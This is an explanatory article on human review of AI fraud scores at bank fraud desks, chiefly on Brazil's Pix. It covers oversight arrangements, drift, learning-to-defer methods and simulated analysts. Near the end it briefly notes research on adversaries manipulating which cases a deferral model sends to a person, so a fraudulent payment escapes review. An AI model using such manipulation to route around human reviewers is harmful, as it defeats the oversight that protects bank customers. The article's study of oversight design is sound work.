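# Joint human and AI decisions as a safeguard against changing risks

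## What is a joint human and AI decision, and when does a risk keep changing?

In a joint decision, a person and an AI system both contribute under a set division of work. Banks, hospitals, security teams and armed forces make many such decisions. Usually the AI recommends and a person decides, and these organizations count the person's part as a safeguard. Whether that safeguard works depends on details that vary a lot from place to place. The fraud desk of a Brazilian bank shows several of these details.

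Brazilians send about 5.9 billion transfers a month through Pix, their central bank's instant payment system. A transfer settles within seconds, and the paying bank cannot take it back. *PixSim* (Zeimarani, Khatib and colleagues, 2026), a simulator of fraud on this system, describes a bank's three options for each outgoing payment: let it pass, block it, or hold it for an analyst. A held payment goes through if no analyst gets to it within 30 minutes by day or 60 at night.

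A model decides which payments are worth holding by scoring each one on how much it resembles past fraud. *Deep Q-Network-based Adaptive Alert Threshold Selection Policy for Payment Fraud Systems* (Shen and Kurshan, 2020) describes how retail banks handled these scores at the time. Business rules turned the score into an alert, which usually went to the customer's phone. Fraud specialists took the alerts that customers ignored or that the automatic route could not handle. They looked through account histories and outside data, and sometimes called the account holder. This work is slow, and it is limited by review capacity, the number of cases people can examine properly in a given time. When alerts exceeded capacity, banks dropped the surplus or put it in a backlog.

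### The reviewer as a control

In risk management, a control is a measure that makes a harm less likely or less severe. Preventive controls act before the harm. Brazil, for example, caps transfers from individual accounts at R$1,000 between 8 p.m. and 6 a.m. unless the customer has raised the limit, and nobody has to make a judgment for the cap to work. Detective controls find a harm that has begun or already happened, as when a bank spots an account that forwards money the moment it arrives. Corrective controls limit the damage afterwards. On Pix, Brazil's instant payment system, the victim's bank can ask the receiving bank to freeze any money left in the account and return it.

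The same analyst can belong under any of these headings, depending on when she sees the payment. She prevents the theft if she refuses the payment while the bank still holds it, but by the next morning she can only detect the theft and start the refund procedure. In 2025, that procedure on Pix returned only 9% of the value that banks accepted as fraud. Recovery is low because stolen money moves quickly. In a case that Zeimarani and colleagues take from the central bank's training material, the first accounts to receive the money forwarded it two to four minutes after it came in, and R$863,000 passed through four rounds of accounts in under five hours.

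Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, apply the same idea to human oversight of AI in general. They treat oversight as one control layer among several and measure its effectiveness by how much it reduces the likelihood and severity of harm. By that measure, having a reviewer (the person who accepts, changes or rejects the AI's recommendation) is not evidence of protection. They also warn that a badly designed arrangement can make the overseer responsible for preventing harm without giving them the means to do it.

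### Ways to divide the decision

Most joint decisions follow one of five arrangements, or a mixture of them.

- The AI advises and a person decides. A model marks suspect regions on a head scan and gives a probability of bleeding, and the radiologist makes the diagnosis.
- The AI acts unless a person vetoes. The system announces an action, waits for a fixed time, and then carries it out.
- The AI acts and a person monitors. Nobody approves single actions, but somebody watches and can step in, as the supervisor of a self-driving vehicle does.
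- The AI decides some cases and passes the rest to people. The handing over of a case is deferral.
- A person and an AI judge the same case independently. A radiologist and a model each read the same mammogram without seeing the other's result, and another reader settles any disagreement.

We can tell whether a person decides or only has a veto by checking whether the case waits or the action goes ahead when she does nothing. The Pix analyst has a time-limited veto because a held payment settles by default, even though she seems to be deciding. This makes no difference on a quiet day, but when there are more alerts than analysts can read, the payments nobody looked at go through.

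The fraud desk also uses deferral, since the model decides on most payments alone. *Human-AI Collaboration in Decision-Making* (2022) points out that fraud analysts see the cases where the model is less confident, rather than a random selection. As a result, a fraud that the model confidently scores as harmless never reaches an analyst, so even a skilled analyst cannot catch it.

In British finance, the advisory arrangement is the most common one for AI agents (systems that carry out multi-step tasks). The Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority, which regulates the industry's conduct, published a survey in October 2026. According to Legal 500's *AI In Financial Services* (2026), 80% of the 105 firms that answered in full had deployed agents, mostly to support decisions that people make and execute. Only 2% of respondents reported agents with broad autonomy, according to Lewis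 Silkin's *Key Lessons From The Bank Of England And FCA's 2026 Survey* (2026). Even counting planned deployments, fewer than 10% expected agents to approve customer outcomes, execute trades or initiate payments. These figures cover only the firms that took part and rely on their own accounts of how work is divided. They don't measure how often the deciding person disagrees with the agent.

Ranking such arrangements goes back to *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (Sheridan and Verplank, 1978), a study of how people steer underwater vehicles remotely. Its scale has ten levels, from a person doing everything to a computer acting without consulting anyone. At levels in between, the computer needs a person's approval to act, or acts unless a person vetoes it. *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) splits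 the work into four functions: gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. A designer can automate each to a different degree. At the fraud desk, software does nearly all the gathering and scoring, but people and software share the choice.

Parasuraman and his co-authors also observed that automation changes what people do as well as replacing some of it. That observation has held up better than the scales. Jamieson and Skraaning agreed with another researcher that such models may not describe how operators behave in complex systems, and that the models' predictions often don't match what happens in real ones. The levels are useful for naming an arrangement but are a poor basis for predicting whether the person in it will catch a mistake.

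### Four ways a risk can change

A model learns from past cases to estimate an outcome, such as fraud, from a case's features (the amount, the hour, the age of the receiving account). Drift is a change over time in the cases a model receives, or in how their features relate to the outcome. Besides drift, humans and AI making a joint decision have to cope with opponents who adapt on purpose and with faults in the AI itself.

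Suppose a hospital uses a model to find bleeding on head scans, and a neighbouring hospital closes. The model now receives scans from many more elderly patients than it had in its training data. Bleeding looks the same as before, but the cases have changed, and the model had little training data for more of them. An ageing population causes this change over decades, while a closure or merger causes it in a day.

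The relation between features and outcome can also change while the cases stay the same. A blood value that predicts death stops doing so once doctors have a drug for the underlying disease. New treatments usually spread over months or years, but a new regulation can change the relation on a fixed date. In 2026, new refund rules for Pix changed the chance that a victim would get stolen money back. The simulator built by Zeimarani and colleagues reproduced the 2025 recovery rate to within 0.006, but not the rate for February to April 2026, when banks were moving to the new procedures at their own pace.

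Fraud poses a further difficulty because someone is trying to get past the control. UK Finance's *Annual Fraud Report 2026* (2026) records that British losses to impersonation scams, fake invoices and fraudsters posing as chief executives fell to record lows in 2025, while losses to purchase, investment and romance scams reached record highs. FStech's *UK fraud losses rise to £1.28bn despite reforms* shows a similar movement, with losses to unauthorised fraud, where the criminal makes the payment, down 5% and losses to authorised fraud, where the victim is talked into making it, up 19%. Annual totals don't show whether the same gangs switched methods or other gangs grew. The effect on a fraud desk is much the same either way, because when the real customer sends the money from her own phone, there are no signs of a stolen password or a strange device.

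Sometimes the opponent attacks the control itself. Banks send one-time passcodes to confirm a customer's identity, and FF News reported that criminals were tricking victims into handing over the codes, then using them to register digital wallets and make payments. The British figures show that the pattern of fraud can shift noticeably within a year, but they are too coarse to show how much faster a single gang can change its approach. Brazil's central bank does not publish shares by type of fraud.

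A fault in the AI can change the risk even when the world stays the same. For example, a data feed might break and send a large number instead of a blank for the age of every receiving account. The model then treats new accounts as old and trustworthy, while its scores still look normal. A fault like this can begin between one payment and the next. It may also begin outside the organisation. Lewis Silkin reports that third parties supplied 53% of the AI systems that firms in the British survey rated as highly material. A bank that rents a model depends on the supplier to tell it when an update changes the model's behaviour.

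These causes call for different repairs. New training data may help with unfamiliar patients but will not fix a broken data feed. A reviewer who handles one case at a time sees only a wrong recommendation in either case. Gaube and colleagues therefore separate real-time oversight, where a radiologist corrects one report, from systemic oversight, where someone monitors results over many cases and has the model retrained or redesigned.

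How quickly the organisation itself adapts also matters. Shen and Kurshan reported in 2020 that banks typically set their alert thresholds (the scores above which a payment triggers an alert) when they retrained their models, and that retrainings were years apart.

### Catch rate, false alarm rate and base rate

The catch rate is the share of frauds that the desk stops. The false alarm rate is the share of honest payments that it flags. The base rate is the share of all payments that are fraudulent, and it affects an analyst's working day more than people tend to expect.

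If a model with a catch rate of 80% and a false alarm rate of 1% checks 10,000 payments, of which 10 are fraudulent, it flags 8 of the frauds and about 100 of the 9,990 honest payments. The analysts get about 108 alerts, and about one in 13 is a fraud. If fraud doubles and the model's two rates stay the same, they get about 116 alerts, and about one in seven is a fraud.

Real base rates are often far lower. On Pix, customers contest 0.030% of transactions, and banks accept 0.0056% as fraud. With the same invented model and the lower rate, a million payments would contain 56 frauds, and the model would flag 45 of them along with some 10,000 honest payments. An analyst would have to review more than 200 alerts to find one fraud, compared with about 43 at the 0.030% rate. The true base rate is unknown because some victims never report fraud, and the true catch rate is also unknown. False alarm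 rates can also be much higher than 1%. *Cost-Sensitive Learning to Defer to Multiple Experts with Workload Constraints* (2024) sets the false alarm rate of its alert model to either 5% or 15% in its experiments.

Catch rates can be measured by value as well as by number of cases. UK Finance reports that banks stopped 70p of every £1 that criminals tried to take through unauthorised fraud in 2025. That figure covers all the banks' defences together, but excludes authorised scams, which were the part of fraud that grew.

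### Relying on advice, and two standards of success

Each recommendation is right or wrong, and the reviewer accepts or rejects it.

| | Reviewer accepts | Reviewer rejects |
|---|---|---|
| AI's advice is right | Appropriate reliance | Needless override |
| AI's advice is wrong | The error goes through | Appropriate reliance |

An override is a reviewer's decision against the AI's recommendation. Appropriate reliance means accepting the AI's advice when it is right and rejecting it when it is wrong. A high acceptance or override rate doesn't prove that reliance is appropriate, because neither rate measures whether the advice was right.

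The accuracy of joint decisions can depend heavily on the accuracy of the AI, as an invented example shows. The AI is right in 90 of 100 yes-or-no cases. The reviewer rejects 6 of its 10 wrong recommendations, but also 9 of its 90 right ones, which leaves 87 correct decisions. Later, the AI is right in only 70 of 100 cases. The reviewer still rejects 60% of the wrong recommendations and 10% of the right ones, which leaves 81 correct decisions.

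| Correct decisions per 100 cases | AI as usual | AI gets worse |
|---|---|---|
| AI alone | 90 | 70 |
| Person alone | 80 | 80 |
| Joint, with this reviewer | 87 | 81 |
| Joint, with a reviewer who accepts everything | 90 | 70 |

One standard for a joint decision is that it should do better than the AI alone. By that standard, this reviewer makes decisions slightly worse in normal times but becomes a safeguard once the AI deteriorates. Suppose the AI is wrong in a share *e* of cases, and the reviewer rejects a share *c* of the wrong advice and a share *f* of the right advice. She adds accuracy when *e* × *c* is larger than (1 − *e*) × *f*. With the numbers above, that happens once the AI is wrong in more than one case in seven.

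The other standard is that the joint decision should do no worse than the unassisted baseline, which is how well the same people do the same task without the AI. The reviewer who accepts everything beats this baseline in normal times, 90 against 80, but falls below it as soon as the AI fails. An organisation that had kept its people and never bought the AI would then be better off. This comparison is the more informative one for a safeguard against changing risks, but it is easy to neglect because somebody has to keep measuring how people perform without the AI.

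Complementarity means that the person and the AI together do better than either would alone. Gaube and colleagues rank it as the highest of several standards. The lowest requires the person to take over when the AI fails or reaches its limits, and the next also requires them to spot the AI's errors and decide whether to override them. In the example, the person and the AI reach complementarity only after the AI gets worse, and only by a single case. That result depends on the assumption that the reviewer keeps their discernment after the change, which would need to be tested with real reviewers.

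Counting correct decisions also treats all mistakes as equally harmful, which they seldom are. Zeimarani and colleagues assume that wrongly blocking a payment does harm worth R$50 plus 2% of the amount, or about R$58 for an average transfer. The average accepted fraud costs R$1,975. On those figures, missing one fraud costs as much as wrongly blocking about 34 honest payments, so a reviewer who lowers the number of correct decisions may still save the bank's customers money.

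## Which cases should the AI decide and which should go to a person?

A fraud team that can review only some of its alerts usually starts with the highest scores. Other organisations give people the cases where the model is least confident. Neither approach accounts for how well the person would judge the case, which can lead to worse decisions. Learning to defer is a family of methods that train a model to decide some cases and hand the rest to a person, taking into account the errors that person is likely to make.

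### From rejecting a case to deferring it

The idea began with machines that could reject a case instead of answering. Chow's *An Optimum Character Recognition System Using Decision Functions* (1957) gave separate weights to misreading a character, reading it correctly and rejecting it. *Classification with Reject Option* (2025) gives what is now called Chow's rule, which is to reject a case when the probability of its most likely answer is below a threshold.

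For a yes-or-no question, suppose the penalty is 1 for a wrong answer and *c* for a rejection. The machine answers yes if the probability of yes is above 1 − *c*, answers no if it is below *c*, and rejects everything in between. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) points out that with *c* = 0.2, probabilities of 0.88 and 0.96 lead to the same decision, because both are above 0.8. An error in the probability changes the decision only if it moves the case across a threshold.

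Chow's rule assigns the same penalty *c* to every rejected case. That is fine if the clerk behind the machine can read nearly everything, but most experts are better at some cases than others. *Predict Responsibly* (Madras, Pitassi and Zemel, 2017) gives the example of a model that looks for melanoma, a skin cancer, and is often wrong about melanomas without pigment. Chow's rule sends these cases to the doctor, but if the doctor is even worse at them than the model, patients are better off with the model's uncertain answer.

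Madras and his co-authors therefore trained the model to minimize the sum of its own errors on the cases it keeps and the person's errors on the cases it hands over. They also proved that the older approach, rejection with a constant *c*, is the special case of deferral in which the person's expected loss is the same on every case.

The same reasoning applies to bias. If a doctor's decisions are biased against a group of patients, a less biased model should decide more of that group's cases. Sending a human the cases that are difficult for the model can make decisions worse for those patients, even though it seems cautious.

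### The optimal rule

Mozannar and Sontag (2020), in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, proved which division of cases produces the fewest errors when all errors count equally. For a case with features *x*, the rule is:

Defer if P(the person is right | *x*) ≥ P(the model's best answer is right | *x*).

The vertical bar means "given", so each side is the chance of being right on cases with these features. The rule doesn't use overall accuracy. If the model's best answer about a scan has a 70% chance of being right and the radiologist is right on 65% of scans like it, the model should decide. If the model's chance on another scan is 95% and the radiologist's is 98%, the radiologist should decide. Chow's rule with *c* = 0.2 would make the wrong choice on both scans.

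Giving each case to whichever of the AI or the person is more likely to be right minimizes the expected number of errors. That number is the sum of the chances of error on each case, so it is smallest when each chance is as small as possible.

The radiologist may also have information that the model lacks, such as how the patient looked in the consulting room. The rule can only estimate her chance of being right as an average over all the scans that the model can't distinguish. It can therefore pick out types of case where her extra information tends to help, but not the individual patients for whom it will.

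Mozannar and Sontag train the model and the deferral rule together by treating "defer" as one more possible answer. This lets a simple model specialise. In their illustration, a single straight line has to separate two classes in each of two groups of cases. No line works for both groups, but the expert classifies one group perfectly, so the best line fits only the other group.

*Cost-Sensitive Learning to Defer to Multiple Experts with Workload Constraints* objects to that specialisation because joint training makes the model worst on the cases it usually hands over, and the model has to decide those cases itself if the analysts are away. Its method therefore trains the model on all cases and estimates the analysts' accuracy separately. The paper shows that with enough data this approach reaches the same optimal rule. A bank that expects staff shortages has good reason to prefer separate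 training, even if a joint model does slightly better when the analysts are available.

### When errors have different costs

Asking a person takes time. *Realizable $H$-Consistent and Bayes-Consistent Loss Functions for Learning to Defer* (2024) accounts for this by adding a fixed penalty for asking to the penalty for the person's errors. If the penalty is 1 for an error and 0.05 for asking, then asking is worthwhile only when the person is at least five percentage points more likely than the model to be right.

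In fraud detection, the two kinds of error also have very different costs. Let *p* be the chance that a payment is fraudulent, *F* the cost of missing a fraud and *B* the cost of blocking an honest payment. Analysts miss a share *m* of the fraudulent payments they review and wrongly block a share *w* of the honest ones. The desk has three options for each alert.

| Option | Expected cost |
|---|---|
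| Release automatically | *p* × *F* |
| Block automatically | (1 − *p*) × *B* |
| Send to an analyst | *p* × *m* × *F* + (1 − *p*) × *w* × *B* |

The bank should release a payment, block it or send it to an analyst, whichever has the lowest expected cost. If no analyst is available, blocking costs less than releasing when the probability of fraud, *p*, is above *B* / (*B* + *F*), where *B* is the cost of a wrong block and *F* is the cost of a missed fraud. If *B* is 50 and *F* is 1,000, the threshold is 1 in 21, or about 4.8%, so the bank should block even a payment that is 95% likely to be honest.

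### When analysts cannot read every alert

So far, the rule treats each case separately. If an analyst were better than the model on every case, the rule would send her all of them, which is more than any desk could review. When review capacity is limited, cases should go to people in order of how much review saves, which is the cost of the cheaper automatic option minus the cost of review. This order can differ a lot from the order of the risk scores, as an invented example of a fraud desk shows.

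The desk gets 900 alerts a day, and its analysts can read 300. The model's scores sort the alerts into three bands. Band A has 100 alerts with 50 frauds, band B has 200 with 20, and band C has 600 with 10. A missed fraud costs 1,000 and a wrongly blocked payment costs 50. Analysts catch 90% of the frauds they read and wrongly block 5% of the honest payments. The table gives the expected cost per alert.

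| Band | Chance of fraud | Release | Block | Review | Saved by review |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50% | 500.00 | 25.00 | 51.25 | −26.25 |
| B | 10% | 100.00 | 45.00 | 12.25 | 32.75 |
| C | 1.7% | 16.67 | 49.17 | 4.13 | 12.54 |

Analysts' time saves the most in band B, followed by band C, although 59 of every 60 alerts in C are honest. Reviewing band A, which most desks would do first because half its alerts are frauds, costs more than blocking all of it. The analysts would spare 47.5 honest customers a day, worth 2,375, but would let through 5 frauds at a cost of 5,000.

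| Band | Highest scores first | Largest saving first |
|---|---|---|
| A | Review all: 5,125 | Block all: 2,500 |
| B | Review all: 2,450 | Review all: 2,450 |
| C | Release all: 10,000 | Review 100: 412.50; release 500: 8,333 |
| Total per day | 17,575 | about 13,696 |

In the first plan, A costs 5,000 for 5 missed frauds and 125 for 2.5 wrong blocks. B costs 2,000 for 2 missed frauds and 450 for 9 wrong blocks, and all 10 frauds in C go through. In the second plan, the 50 honest payments in A cost 50 each. Analysts review 100 alerts in C, which contain 1.67 frauds on average. They miss a tenth of those frauds and wrongly block 4.9 honest payments. The other 500 alerts contain 8.33 frauds, all of which go through.

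The second plan costs about 3,879 less a day. Of this, 2,625 comes from no longer reviewing A and 1,254 from using the freed places on C. If the scores also rank alerts well within C, the desk would save more by reading the top 100 instead of a random 100.

With these costs and error rates, review saves the most when the chance of fraud is 4.8%, where releasing and blocking have the same expected cost, and it saves nothing below about 0.3% or above about 32%. Each further review saves 12.54 until the analysts have read all of C, so an extra analyst is worth hiring if each alert she reads costs less than that.

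The method used to choose which cases go to experts affects how many experts an organisation needs. Liu, Gallego and Barbieri (2022), in *Incorporating uncertainty in learning to defer algorithms for safe computer-aided diagnosis*, compared a standard deferral method with one that also used the model's uncertainty. For pleural effusion, which is fluid around the lungs, both methods reached an F1 score of 0.96 (a measure that combines missed cases and false alarms). The standard method sent 69% of patients to experts, while the method that used uncertainty sent 36%. A hospital that compared only F1 scores would miss this difference in workload.

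### Tests with simulated analysts

The analysts at the invented desk are all equally good. If they differ, the desk also has to choose who gets which case, and choosing case by case can lead to much larger losses than necessary. Suppose Ana and Bea can each take one more case. The first would result in a loss of 2 with Ana or 3 with Bea, and the second a loss of 2 with Ana or 20 with Bea. If the desk gives the first case to Ana because she is better at it, Bea gets the second, and the total loss is 22. If Bea takes the first case and Ana the second, the total is 5.

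*FiFAR* (Alves, Sampaio and colleagues, 2023) presents a dataset for testing this kind of choice. Most of the team worked at Feedzai, a company that sells fraud-detection software. The dataset contains a million synthetic applications to open a bank account, which three of the team had earlier helped to generate from real, anonymised applications. The 50 fraud analysts are also simulated. A formula sets each analyst's chance of making an error based on the application's features and, for most analysts, the model's score. Some analysts rely heavily on the score, some use only a few features, and some are more likely to wrongly refuse older applicants.

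The researchers then limited how many cases each analyst could take and tested three methods in 300 scenarios. The simplest method sorted each batch by risk score, refused the riskiest 5% automatically, gave the next cases to analysts at random until their capacity ran out, and accepted the rest. The other two used a model of each analyst's likely errors to assign cases. One assigned them one at a time, and the other looked for the assignment of the whole batch with the lowest total cost.

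Score order with random assignment, the simplest method, did best when the team included all types of analyst. The researchers added up each method's missed frauds and wrong refusals, counting about 19 wrong refusals as one missed fraud. The fraud model alone had a weighted error total of 918. The simplest method's total was between 746 and 768, depending on the scenario, and the better of the two methods that modelled the analysts had a total between 765 and 786. Alves and his co-authors suspect that the training data contained too few frauds to estimate each analyst's errors well. Assigning the whole batch at once did beat random assignment on teams whose analysts were easier to predict because they all relied on the model's score, used few features or were biased against older applicants.

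Because the plan relied on knowledge of each analyst, it also depended on who came to work. When the desk could send half of each batch to people and half the analysts were absent, the cost of whole-batch assignment rose from about 767 to 782, while the cost of random assignment hardly changed.

A later study by several of the same researchers, *Cost-Sensitive Learning to Defer to Multiple Experts with Workload Constraints*, got better results from modelling the analysts. It used the same kind of applications, but with nine simulated analysts and a second model that could also decide alerts. One model estimated how likely each analyst was to be right about each alert, and a solver then looked for the lowest-cost assignment within everyone's workload limits. Only the solver used these limits, so a change of shifts didn't require retraining.

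The researchers tested six scenarios, combining two alert rates with three ratios between the costs of the two errors, and ran 25 variations of each. On average, their method cut the cost of errors by 8.4%. The method did significantly better than an established deferral method in five scenarios, and the result in the sixth was inconclusive. In one of the middle scenarios, errors cost 4.58 per 100 alerts when the second model decided every alert, 4.0 when alerts were randomly assigned among the analysts and the model, 3.63 with the established method and 3.4 with the new one.

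These studies are good evidence about methods of assigning cases to analysts whose error patterns are known, but not that real analysts improve on a model, because the researchers chose how accurate the simulated analysts would be. In the later study, they set every analyst's decisions to cost less, on average, than refusing all the flagged applications. Alves and colleagues say that a real desk would need data from its own staff. The contrast between the two studies suggests that a desk with little data on its analysts should start with a simple rule.

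### Where the calculation can go wrong

The invented desk knew that its analysts catch 90% of frauds. A real bank has to estimate this rate, and a small change in the estimate can change the best plan. If analysts caught just over 95% of the frauds in band A, reviewing A would be cheaper than blocking it. At about 98%, the spare places would be better used on A than on C. An analyst who caught 92 of 100 known frauds could easily have a true catch rate of 90% or 95%, so a bank may need years of records to tell which plan is better.

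Even plenty of data may not be enough to predict which decisions will be right. *Cost-Sensitive Learning to Defer to Multiple Experts with Workload Constraints* used about 2,900 past decisions per simulated analyst, but in the scenarios where wrong refusals carried the smallest penalty, its predictions ranked decisions worse than chance.

Its simulated analysts were also much less accurate than the invented ones. In one middle scenario, they missed about 17% of the frauds they read and refused about 28% of the honest applicants. At those error rates, reviewing an alert in B at the invented desk would save about 15.50 instead of 32.75, and reviewing one in C would save almost nothing. The advice to read low-scoring alerts therefore depends on analysts seldom blocking honest customers.

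Deferral can change how accurate people are. The same study warns that a very good analyst may get all the hardest cases, do worse than she did on an ordinary mix, and then look bad in her evaluation. It suggests giving every analyst some randomly chosen cases, which would allow a fair comparison and provide fresh data on their accuracy. People's accuracy also varies over time, which the calculation ignores.

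The example also assumed that analysts' errors are independent of the model's: they catch 90% of frauds in every band, so the frauds the model misses are no harder for them than any others. The optimal rule doesn't need this assumption if the person's accuracy is known for each type of case, but a bank makes it whenever it uses one average for all cases. Suppose analysts catch 98% of the obvious frauds in A, 90% in B, and only half of the well-disguised ones in C. Reviewing the highest scores first then costs 13,575 a day, while the plan that had seemed better costs about 14,362. The usual practice of reviewing the highest scores first can therefore be the right one if people and the model miss the same frauds.

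The FiFAR simulations show that shared errors can make human review less useful. With random assignment, a team of standard analysts reduced the model's cost by about 20%, while a team that relied heavily on the model's score reduced it by only about 11%. The size of this difference comes from the simulation, but any team would correct fewer of the model's errors if its judgments mostly repeated the model's.

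The risk scores also have to be calibrated, meaning that about 10% of the payments with a score of 10% are frauds. Small errors often do no harm. Blocking is cheapest for A whether the chance of fraud is 40% or 60%. But if C contained 18 frauds instead of 10, releasing 500 of its alerts would cost 15,000 instead of 8,333, and the scores would look the same.

Calibration is a particular problem for cases unlike anything in the training data, because a model can be very confident about them without good reason. *Classification with Reject Option* separates rejection for ambiguity, where similar past cases had different outcomes, from rejection for novelty, where few or no similar cases exist. A desk therefore needs a separate check for novelty, and it shouldn't assume that its analysts know how to handle novel cases either. *Uncertainty-Aware Systems for Human-AI Collaboration* proposes changing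 the deferral policy when this kind of uncertainty is high. Opponents may also try to manipulate which cases go to a person. Montreuil's *Towards Robust Human–AI Decision-Making via Learning-to-Defer* studies such attacks and defences against them. On a fraud desk, a successful attack might keep a payment among the cases that no analyst reviews.

Finally, the calculation needs a cost for each kind of error. If a wrong block costs more than about 124, rather than 50, the spare places should go to A instead of C. Banks have no obvious way to tell which figure is right. The later study of simulated analysts tested cases where one missed fraud cost as much as about 3.5 to 88 wrong refusals, and its method's advantage varied with that ratio.

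Putting a single price on errors also hides which people are affected by them. In the FiFAR data, models tend to raise more false alarms about applicants aged 50 or over. With the fraud model alone, the false alarm rate for the better-treated age group was only a third of the rate for the other group. With a team made up entirely of analysts biased against older applicants, that ratio fell to between 0.19 and 0.26. Yet this team had lower total costs than the standard one under every method of assignment, so a bank that looked only at total costs would have preferred it.

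### Automatic blocks and the right to appeal

The cheaper plan for the invented desk stops 6.5 more frauds a day than the other plan, but it wrongly blocks about 64 honest payments a day instead of 11.5. Fifty of these are in band A, where no person reviews the payments. The plan is cheaper because each wrong block counts for only 50, however it affects the customer.

A price of 50 may be about right for many customers, who pay another way and forget about it, but it is far too low for someone paying a deposit on a flat that afternoon. Wrongly refusing to open an account can do even more damage. Alves and colleagues point out that it can leave a person without a bank account or access to credit. The harm may also fall on the same people repeatedly, because whatever made a customer look suspicious the first time will probably still be there the next time. An analyst might notice how much is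 at stake for a particular customer, which an average price can't reflect.

Automatic blocking also hides whether the blocked payments were fraudulent, a problem known as selective labels. If the share of frauds in band A fell from half to a quarter, the desk would be blocking 75 legitimate payments a day instead of 50, and its records might look no different. One remedy is for analysts to examine a random sample of blocked payments and contact the customers. At the invented desk, ten such checks a day would mean ten fewer reviews of band C payments and cost about 125.

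An appeal brings in the customer, the one person who usually knows whether the payment was honest. Appeals also make good use of scarce review time, because honest customers have more reason to complain than fraudsters do. Suppose all 50 honest customers in A appeal, along with 5 of the 50 fraudsters, and an analyst reviews each appeal with the usual error rates. She releases 47.5 honest payments and, on average, half a fraud. If a quick reversal reduces the harm of a wrong block from 50 to 10, customers save 1,900. The released frauds cost 500, and the desk gives up 55 reviews in C that would have saved about 690. The appeals still leave everyone together about 710 a day better off.

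This result depends on generous assumptions. Many honest customers won't appeal, because they don't know that they can, don't have the time or expect to lose. If 20 fraudsters appealed instead of 5, the extra frauds and reviews would cancel the gain. A bank could offer appeals voluntarily whenever it calculated that they were worthwhile. The argument for making appeal a right is that the customer bears much of the harm, while the bank decides what value to put on that harm in the calculation. A bank that counts only its own lost fees will block too much and conclude that appeals don't justify the staff they need.

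An appeal against a blocked payment works only if someone with the time and authority to release the payment examines the case afresh. An analyst who only rechecks the same score will mostly confirm the block. Checking the customer's identity isn't enough either, because the victim of an authorised scam is the real account holder and may sincerely believe the payment is safe. The analyst has to find out who is receiving the money and what the customer has been told about it.

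## How can the division of work keep up with a changing risk?

A bank's fraud desk works in two cycles. In the decision cycle, a payment arrives, the model scores it, and a rule releases it, blocks it or sends it to an analyst. In the revision cycle, the bank updates the model, the rule's threshold or the analysts' instructions. To do this, staff check how past decisions turned out, detect a change, decide what to revise, test the revision, switch to it and keep a fallback. A decision takes minutes, but at the banks that Shen and Kurshan described in 2020, a revision could take years. Good analysts can't make up for a revision cycle that has stopped, because they see only the payments that the rule sends them.

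### Noticing a change among low-scoring alerts

The hypothetical desk from the previous section uses its cheaper plan. It blocks all 100 alerts in band A, reviews all 200 in band B, reviews a random 100 of the 600 in band C and releases the other 500. A missed fraud still costs 1,000 and a wrong block 50, and the analysts are as accurate as before.

Suppose a gang learns to make its payments look harmless, and band C now contains 40 frauds a day instead of 10. The desk still gets 900 alerts with the same scores, but the old rule costs about 39,183 a day instead of 13,696 because about 33 frauds go out among the payments that nobody reads.

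| Rule | Band A | Band B | Band C | Total per day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old rule | Block: 2,500 | Review: 2,450 | Review 100: 900; release 500: 33,333 | about 39,183 |
| Block the unread C alerts | Block: 2,500 | Review: 2,450 | Review 100: 900; block 500: 23,333 | about 29,183 |
| Also move all reviews to C | Block: 2,500 | Block: 9,000 | Review 300: 2,700; block 300: 14,000 | 28,200 |

The change shows up in the 100 C alerts that analysts already read each day, where they used to find about 1.5 frauds and now find about 6. An alarm set at six finds a day would have gone off by mistake less than twice a year, and it detects this change within two days on average. Because the 100 alerts are a random sixth of the band, the desk can also estimate the band's daily total of frauds. Multiplying six finds by six gives 36, and allowing for the tenth of frauds that analysts miss gives 40.

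A desk that reads only the highest scores doesn't notice the change. Its analysts work through A and B and find as many frauds as before, while the daily cost rises from 17,575 to 47,575. The desk learns of the problem only when victims complain. Reading the 100 highest scores within C may catch more fraud on an ordinary day, but it would miss a gang whose payments score at the bottom of the band. The desk also couldn't use the number of frauds found to estimate the total in C.

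A fraud desk has to review some low-risk cases at random, even though most of them will be legitimate. *Machine Learning for Fraud Detection in E-Commerce* (2021) describes a choice between investigating the most suspicious cases and investigating those from which the model would learn most. *Consistency of Selection Strategies for Fraud Detection* (2025) warns that a model can learn the wrong patterns if investigators choose claims by predicted risk alone. It proposes selecting the riskiest claims most often, but not always, and giving even the least risky a small chance of selection. For card payments, *Streaming Active Learning Strategies for Real-Life Credit Card Fraud Detection* (2018) describes using part of the review budget for cases the model is unsure about and, occasionally, for random ones. Random reviews matter because new fraud can appear among cases the model is confident about.

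Random review finds little when fraud is rare. On Pix, banks accept about one payment in 18,000 as fraud, so an analyst who read 100 random payments a day would find a fraudulent one roughly every six months. Random review works for low-scoring alerts, of which at least 1% are fraudulent, but for payments that trigger no alert, the bank relies mostly on customers to report fraud.

### Missing and late outcomes

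Selective labels, such as the unknown outcomes of blocked payments, are also a problem for other institutions. *Human-AI Collaboration in Decision-Making* gives the examples of courts, which see a rearrest only if they grant bail, and lenders, which see a default only if they make the loan.

The cheapest rule in the table blocks everything in band B without review, so the desk wouldn't notice if the frauds there fell from 20 a day to 4. Moving ten reviews a day from band C to randomly chosen cases in band B would cost only about 49. Over two weeks, those reviews would find about 13 frauds if there were still 20 a day, and two or three if there were only 4.

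Analysts' verdicts can also be wrong. In their simulator of Pix fraud, Zeimarani and colleagues assume that analysts refuse 85% of the payments made by a thief who has taken over an account, but only 55% of those that a victim was talked into making. If criminals switched from taking over accounts to persuading victims to pay, analysts would find about a third fewer frauds even if the true number stayed the same, and the desk might relax its rule just as analysts were missing more fraud. Test cases with known answers can help to measure the analysts' catch rate separately.

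Selective labels also make retraining harder. *Human-AI Collaboration in Decision-Making* points out that a deferral model needs to know what a person would have decided on every training case, while an operating desk has such decisions only for the cases it deferred, which are not typical of the rest. A bank can still see which released payments turn out to be fraud, so it can compare two rules by the share of payments each blocks and the share of released payments that are fraudulent, without knowing how many of the blocked ones were.

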